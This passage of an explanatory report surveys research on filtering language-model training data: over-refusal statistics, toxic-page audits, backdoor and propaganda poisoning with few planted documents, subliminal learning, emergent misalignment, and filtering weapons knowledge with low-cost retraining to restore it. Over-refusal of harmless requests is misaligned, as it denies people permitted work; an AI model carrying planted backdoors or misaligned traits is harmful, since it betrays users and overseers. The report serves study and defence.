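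The students' reasons show how much these decisions depend on values. They chose to keep an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because they thought removing it would make sex workers less visible, but to remove promotional copy about webcam performers because they thought it objectified sex workers. Many developers would drop both as spam. The students also favoured keeping a sentence that accused the Democrats of letting in foreigners to win votes, which they considered a political viewpoint, though another rater might have removed it as a false claim.

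Guardrails check conversations, but the 91.3% keep rate comes from running them on sentences from web pages, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten blocked chats are harmless. Among the sentences that no filter had caught, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, categories that make more sense for a chatbot's answer than for a sentence that somebody has already published.

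### Removing text for its style

Developers usually discard much more text for low quality than for harm. To build a typical quality filter, they collect reference texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. They then train a classifier to tell these from random web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble the reference texts.

The choice of reference texts therefore determines what counts as quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that no reference collection is likely to include every kind of good writing, so a good page in an unfamiliar style can get a low score. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) cites research by Gururangan and colleagues in which quality filters favoured writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups. The scores did not correlate with whether a text was true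 or had won a Pulitzer Prize.

Quality filters are not a substitute for safety filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that two quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences other filters had flagged as toxic than of sentences overall. One trained on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences. One trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 69% of the flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences.

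*DataComp-LM* (2024), a public testbed for comparing training corpora, had 16 graduate students and professors who work on AI judge the quality of 499 web documents. Three of them rated each document as good or bad for training a language model. Any two raters agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

The developers then checked whether the filters that best matched these judgements also produced the best models. They measured the match by how often a filter scored a document that the raters liked above one that they didn't. AskLLM, a filter that uses a language model to rate each document, did this about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for several simple classifiers. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on a set of language and knowledge tests, while models trained on the selections of several of the simple classifiers scored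 above 31. The best and worst of those classifiers matched the raters about equally well.

Noisy human labels don't seem to explain this, because the developers found no clear relationship on individual tests even when they used only the 281 documents on which the raters agreed unanimously. They suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text. This is plausible because a rater sees one page at a time and can't tell whether the corpus already has ten thousand like it. The experiment used small models and only about 500 documents, so it can't rule out a weak link between human judgement and training value. But it suggests that developers should test a quality filter by training a model on the text it keeps, as well as by asking people whether they like that text.

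The choice of reference texts made a large difference in the same project. The test score was 41.0 when the classifier was trained to look for instruction-following examples and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and 35.7 when the reference was Wikipedia.

### Can other pages replace what is lost?

A developer might argue that wrongly removing good documents matters little in a large corpus, because most of what they contain also appears elsewhere. There is good evidence for this in mainstream English text. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping only the top-scoring 10% of documents produced a better model (scoring 41.0) than keeping 15% (39.8) or 20% (38.7). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that discarded about half of all documents for not being English, 24% of the rest for low quality and 12% as duplicates. In DataComp-LM's comparison, the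 resulting corpus still produced a better model than three other open corpora.

The arithmetic also supports the reply if errors are random. If a filter wrongly removes 2% of pages, a fact that appears on 1,000 pages loses about 20 of them. A fact that appears on only three pages has an 8-in-a-million chance of disappearing completely (0.02³). At the 42% removal rate for African American English, that chance rises to about one in 13 (0.42³).

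However, filter errors often aren't random. If a filter is triggered by a word that every page on a subject has to use, it will remove all of those pages, whether there are three or a thousand. Adding more pages on the subject then doesn't help, just as adding more raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

The reply also depends on having text to spare, which is rarely true of small languages. Dodge and colleagues point out that tools for identifying languages work much better for English than for others, so filtering a small language starts with more mistakes. There are also fewer pages to replace any good ones lost. Even within English, some countries supply very little text. The team found only 0.03% as many C4 pages hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, though many Nigerian sites may use servers abroad.

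Small groups have the same problem. If an article about same-sex marriage law is deleted, other pages can supply the legal facts, but they may not replace a first-person account from someone the law affected. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained without such text to work less well on writing by and about minorities, but they did not test this by training models on C4 with and without it.

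Specialist subjects are at risk because a few documents may hold most of the detail, and many of these subjects need words that look alarming out of context. Good test scores can hide all these losses if the tests mainly cover mainstream English and general knowledge. *DataComp-LM* names fairness and multilingual ability as areas in which its testbed needs to expand.

### Refusing harmless requests

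A finished chatbot can also withhold good content by refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal in 21 models that anyone can download, most of them small or a few generations old. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to look risky, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Such prompts are much rarer in everyday use, so these rates are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often users are refused.

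Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused the largest share of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. Moving a model's refusal threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately can make fewer of both.

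Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, a related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to reply in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

Newer versions don't always improve. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that asked models to answer as a person from a particular social group. Later Llama and Qwen models refused fewer of these prompts than earlier versions did, but Google's Gemma 2 models refused many more than their predecessors. The mid-sized Gemma 2 model refused 13.18% of the time when asked to judge how offensive a text was.

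Specialists may meet refusals in their ordinary work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on 141 requests about protein design. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had run into such refusals itself. It grouped the requests into 47 sets of three, changing only the target within each set. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. The team put each request to each model five times, and three AI judges classified the answers.

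Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates include the riskiest third of the requests, where some refusals may be sensible, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting risky requests, which suggests that it was refusing more of the harmless ones.

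Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues infer that these refusals came from the service through which users reach the models, not from each model's own reasoning about the request. A biologist is refused either way, and a single refusal can stop the whole job in an automated research pipeline.

Guardrails can also react to details that have nothing to do with harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, a safety filter refused 89% of requests to Claude Opus 5.5 when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Two earlier models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, refused none of the requests. The researchers couldn't find the cause, because the filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

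## How much bad content gets through, and how little of it does harm?

Filters that discard a lot of good text still let bad text through. To measure how much, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o label three million web pages. One million came from Common Crawl, and one million each from C4 and the newer FineWeb, both public datasets made by filtering Common Crawl. The researchers looked for five kinds of harm, and called a page "toxic" if it promoted the harm and "topical" if it only discussed it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while an article about drug policy is topical.

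| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as health disinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

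The filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, have a much smaller share of sexual pages than Common Crawl, as expected from blocklists of sexual words. The other four harms together make up about 2.1% of Common Crawl, 1.9% of C4 and 3.4% of FineWeb, so filtering made little difference in C4, and the share rose in FineWeb. Quality filters probably explain the increase. They remove shopping sites and similar pages, so news, health and law make up more of what remains, as do harmful pages written in the same kind of prose. Most of the toxic self-harm pages were about extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, which people can write about fluently without using any blocklisted words.

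At C4's rate, a corpus of a billion pages would contain 21 million toxic ones.

### How far to trust the labels

Two in-house specialists independently labelled 491 pages to check GPT-4o's labels. They agreed well, scoring 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. GPT-4o had 87% precision and 79% recall for toxic pages when compared with the specialists' labels.

But up to a third of the test pages were toxic, because the team chose them to cover every harm. The figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 6% of the non-toxic pages in the test. Its false-positive rate must have been lower in the three corpora, where it flagged only 2–4% of all pages, so ordinary pages must be easier to label. Even so, a false-positive rate of 1% would account for nearly half of the pages flagged as toxic in C4. The recall figure is uncertain too, because the team drew candidates for the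 test from pages that an earlier, broader prompt had picked out, so the test leaves out any harmful pages that prompt missed.

Many of GPT-4o's errors were on pages like the museum's chapter on segregation, because it often failed to distinguish reporting a hateful remark from making one. Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false positives were of this kind too. GPT-4o's recall for hate and violence was only 61%. Its precision was lowest for self-harm, at 59%, and the self-harm test included only 12 toxic pages. FineWeb's 1.6%, the most striking increase in the table, is therefore one of the least certain figures.

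The audit covers only English pages in public corpora, so the rates may differ in other languages and in companies' private corpora.

### Damage that depends on the share

We can't infer how a corpus affects a model just from the amount of toxic text in it. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of 10,376 web passages, each cut where a harmful continuation was most likely. The models produced toxic text about 76% of the time after toxic openings and about 10% of the time after safe ones. The team had no models trained on cleaner text for comparison, so it couldn't determine how much of this toxic output came from toxic pages in the training data.

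A controlled experiment is possible with corrupted text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of models, one on clean text and the other on a corpus with a known share of corrupted tokens. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. The damage roughly followed a power law:

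relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

C and a vary with the model's size and how far its training has gone. Standard theory predicts that a is 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured values weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show with a simplified model that a can fall below 2 when rare examples carry much of the useful information. For one such distribution of rare examples, a is ½ if the number of things to learn grows in step with the data, and 1 if data is plentiful. Cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Adding clean text reduces this sort of damage, though perhaps slowly.

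### Damage that depends on the count

Someone who plants text in training data usually wants to change one behaviour while the model otherwise seems normal. A backdoor does this by making the model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus.

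The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the earlier billion-page example, 250 pages would be a thousandth of the 250,000 bad pages left after filtering.

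A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the planted examples. But continued training on clean text did gradually weaken another backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which switched a model from English to German. The number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data for this backdoor too, and for one that they added during post-training.

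The threshold of 250 may not hold for subtler behaviours or larger corpora. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the largest corpus in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of Beam's 13.7 trillion. The theory from Halder and colleagues neither supports nor contradicts a constant number, because it concerns overall quality on clean text, which a model can predict well while carrying a backdoor.

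*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides better support. The researchers planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how much more often the model preferred the favoured company. They report the planted text as a share of the corpus, and multiplying that share by the size of each corpus gives the approximate count.

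| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of planted examples shifted the models' preferences by similar amounts, even when their share of the training data differed tenfold. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect. After that, a planted share of 0.1% still shifted preferences by 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Backdoors may be harder to remove, since they survived safety training in earlier work that the paper cites.

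### How much planted text survives

The same researchers estimated how many planted documents get past the filters by simulating planted comments on archived web pages, without touching any live site. When software extracted each page's text, 71.9% of the comments survived. Filtering kept 5.5% of those, so about 4% reached the finished corpus. Only 3.4% of web pages had comments, so the figure across all pages is 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%).

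Pages with ordinary comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments, so the filters offered little specific protection against planted text. Some developers have a model rewrite their web text before training, and the researchers found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. All these figures come from simulations with one public set of filters, and a large company's crawler and filters could give quite different results.

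*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a similar survival rate for another kind of junk, the mazes of machine-generated nonsense pages that some website owners use to trap AI crawlers. When the study reconstructed FineWeb's filters, they kept 3.0% of archived maze pages. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb itself found one maze page, whose scrambled sentences the language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. One such page will do no noticeable harm, but if someone planted text in bulk and it survived at the same rate, enough could get through to matter.

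### Bad examples that nobody could spot

A careful reader could notice a planted claim or a page of gibberish, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers, also passed from one model to another through numbers.

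Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that mentioned the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also ran a version in which every original sentence criticised the animal. The table shows how much more often these copies named the animal as their favourite than copies trained on paraphrases from a model that was not told to love it.

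| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

Training on insults about dolphins could thus increase a model's preference for them. No rater could have caught this by reading the sentences, because each faithfully paraphrased a harmless or hostile original. However, the effect was large for only two of the five animals. The team also relied on AI judges to check the paraphrases, so faint hints of meaning may have remained.

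The evidence for subliminal learning is strongest when the model that generates the training data and the model trained on it start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a small enough training step on the first model's output, on any topic, moves the second model towards the first. Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is mixed. In a positive case that Gisler and colleagues describe, the text still contained detectable associations with the trait. Chatbot text collected by a crawler is therefore less likely to transmit traits this way than material that a developer generates with a close relative of the model it is training.

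If reading the data can't reveal the trait, a developer can examine the models instead. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a method, STIFLE, that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. They had one model generate data for ten tasks, such as summarising news or continuing lists of names. They then trained a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and compared how the parameters had changed. Each task needs different skills, so most changes vary between copies, but the hidden trait produces a small change that is nearly the same in every copy.

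STIFLE finds this change by, in effect, dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose one change averages 5 across the copies with a variance of 10, and another averages 1 with a variance of 0.1. The results are 0.5 and 10, so the small but steady change stands out. When the researchers removed that change, the model lost its preference for the animal and remained about as good at the task. When they exaggerated the change, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, from which a developer could identify the trait.

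The method always returns a direction, even when no harmful trait exists, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. They left open whether it can find a trait that appears only under certain conditions, as a backdoor does.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Developers use far fewer examples in post-training than in pretraining, so each can have more influence. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a short additional round of training, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

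Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

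Researchers at OpenAI later got the same effect from wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which is a problem for human moderation because raters are more likely to miss subtle mistakes. But a model had written all of this advice on request. When the team used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

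Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. On one account, a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and narrow bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nadaf found a comparable structure in a smaller model before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't explain why that behaviour leads to broader misalignment.

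On the rival account, the spread is ordinary generalisation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The less similar the question, the less misaligned the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models the team simply told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Switching the training examples between advice and code, while keeping their content, cut misalignment by about half on average.

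Both accounts could be partly right if training strengthens a bad character that appears mainly in situations resembling the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open, partly because studies use different models, data and tests. The researchers also warn that reported rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the AI judge and the cut-off scores. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, they found that some models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

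### What clean text can dilute

Wang and colleagues found that just 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. If good examples do cancel out bad ones, emergent misalignment is a minor concern, because real training data always contains both. But they tested the model with general questions, which may not have revealed everything it had learned.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The team then asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer in a Python template, which resembled the bad examples. With the template, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% only increased misaligned answers from 22.3% to 25.0%.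 Some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code, and also when the team trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that adding unrelated chat didn't eliminate the misalignment caused by bad advice.

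Clean text seems to dilute bad text best when it covers the same material. A model that sees a wrong date on one page will see the right one on many others, and scattered garbled pages have no consistent pattern for it to learn. Clean text seldom contains a trigger phrase or an unusual format, so it rarely counteracts what a model learns from bad examples that do. A subliminal trait can be present in everything a model writes, so deleting suspicious items won't remove it.

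The harm done by the toxic pages in C4 and FineWeb is harder to judge. They are varied, and most have no special trigger, but at 2–4% of a corpus they are common enough for a model to learn the patterns of such text. The fine-tuning experiments also don't show what happens when a few insecure programs end up in a web-sized corpus, where their share would be far below 5%. There is clearer evidence that planted text can do harm even when it makes up a small percentage of the corpus. A developer who halves the share of toxic pages from 4% to 2% still doesn't know whether the corpus contains 250 documents with the same trigger.

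## Does removing text keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Although 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model, it probably needs far more text to learn a science. A filter that catches most of the text on a dangerous subject might therefore keep the knowledge out, even if it misses some pages. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have the most to gain from such filtering, because their users can switch off any guardrail and undo most refusals with a short round of extra training.

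O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus.

### A word list and a second check

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but safe to publish. Its makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and made a blocklist of the 6,178 terms most specific to them. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then check the flagged documents and release the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

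The blocklist covers a lot of ordinary medicine; a random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine" and "antimicrobial surfaces". In tests it had 98% recall but only 44–58% precision, even though over a third of the test documents should have been flagged, a far higher share than on the web. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed only 0.94%. If the classifier is right, about eight in nine of the flagged documents should not have been flagged. The recall figure is less certain because the blocklist had already flagged all the web pages in the test.

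For the "strong" filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, so the 8.42% comes from the blocklist alone. For the "weak" filter, they did the same for most of the training but added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. They also trained a model using the classifier throughout.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
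|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. The filtered models did little better than that when the prompt didn't list the four options together and the team checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. When the prompt listed the options, the models scored about 10 points above chance, perhaps partly because multiple-choice questions reward test-taking tricks. General ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and is probably luck.

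Using the classifier throughout worked nearly as well as the strong filter while removing less text. A developer who also wants the model to know about vaccines therefore has a good reason to run the second check.

### How 2.9 points became 33%

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered text. At what they call a medium model size, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because a model that knew nothing would still get 25% of the answers right by guessing:

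share of advantage kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67%

The 33% figure means that the filtered model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance is sensible, but a reader could easily think the model answered a third fewer questions correctly, when its accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model's score was also not far above chance, so the result doesn't show how the same filter would affect a model that scores well on the subject.

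By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the advantage when the answer options were shown and 84% when the answers were scored separately. The two experiments used different questions, models and filters, so these higher percentages don't prove that the *Deep Ignorance* filter was better. At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose, though their mathematics results were noisy.

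A classifier that does well on synthetic test documents can still filter real training data poorly. Anthropic had no labelled examples of weapons text, so the team tested all but one of its classifiers on documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored best on these. But when the team added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. They also read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and judged that they had been flagged correctly, but this check can't reveal what the classifier missed.

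### The cost of putting it back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the WMDP papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

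Overcoming this resistance costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more, and they expect the text to be harder to get. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, since the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, and an attacker doesn't need test questions. Text with real weapons details would be much harder to find than these papers, but how much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

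O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make retraining harder by adding papers that Claude had rewritten to contain false biology. This barely slowed the retraining, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the fake papers still taught the models enough about how biology texts sound to help them guess.

Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79. The damage also varied widely between virus families, which an average would not show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the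 largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, while its predictions of how mutations affect proteins from the influenza family hardly changed.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but a user can also paste information into a prompt, and many chatbots can search the web. To test whether filtered models can use information in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

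Circuit breaking did block these answers, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user could find any passage the model finds by searching, and so gains little from the model. This is convincing for questions that anyone can answer by reading one abstract, but less so for an assistant that can find twenty papers, work out which methods fit together and explain why an experiment failed. Keeping particular facts out of a chatbot therefore provides less protection as chatbots get better at research.

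The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using the model.

### Hiding words instead of deleting pages

Deleting whole documents discards their harmless parts and still leaves stray sentences about the subject in documents that pass the filter. Those sentences can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English pages but learned basic French from occasional French quotations.

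Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Loss masking, one of their two filtering methods, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

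With removal, the paper's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

After further training to answer questions, the token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked about everyday health problems, it wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". It did as well as the unfiltered model on science outside medicine and biology, and did slightly worse on biology.

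Rathi and Radford separately measured how much retraining it takes to undo the filter, which the 7,000 figure doesn't cover. They retrained the filtered models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They then compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

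*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeats the comparison with models of up to a billion parameters, and its results show more clearly what happens to biology. It measures each model's loss on exam questions, which rises as the model assigns the right answer a lower probability.

| Method (1-billion-parameter model) | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
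| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering damaged the model's knowledge of both medicine and biology more than twice as much as document filtering did. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering removes less biology for the same loss of medicine, because a document filter would have to remove much more text to do equal damage to medicine. But a developer who chooses token filtering for its stronger effect on medicine can expect to lose more biology as well.

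The last row of the table shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. They filter out the medical documents, then use some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the loss on medicine the most and hurt performance on biology much less than token filtering did.

Undoing the filtering took very little text. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, while the model had trained on some 20 billion tokens. The figures for document and token filtering are less than a thousandth of the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi set an easier goal. They stopped when the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model without this extra training. A model can get much of the way there by learning the style and vocabulary of such articles, whereas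 *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions.

### How bad are bad labels?

Rathi and Radford studied whether removing text keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, which matters for any filter that starts from human or automatic labels. They labelled training tokens automatically, using patterns of activity inside a larger model that respond to medical text, and trained classifiers on those labels. The best classifier disagreed with the labels 11% of the time, and the labels themselves contain mistakes.

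To see how much errors matter, they made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping its decisions at random. A decision ends up right if the classifier was right and the decision stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of decisions flipped, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

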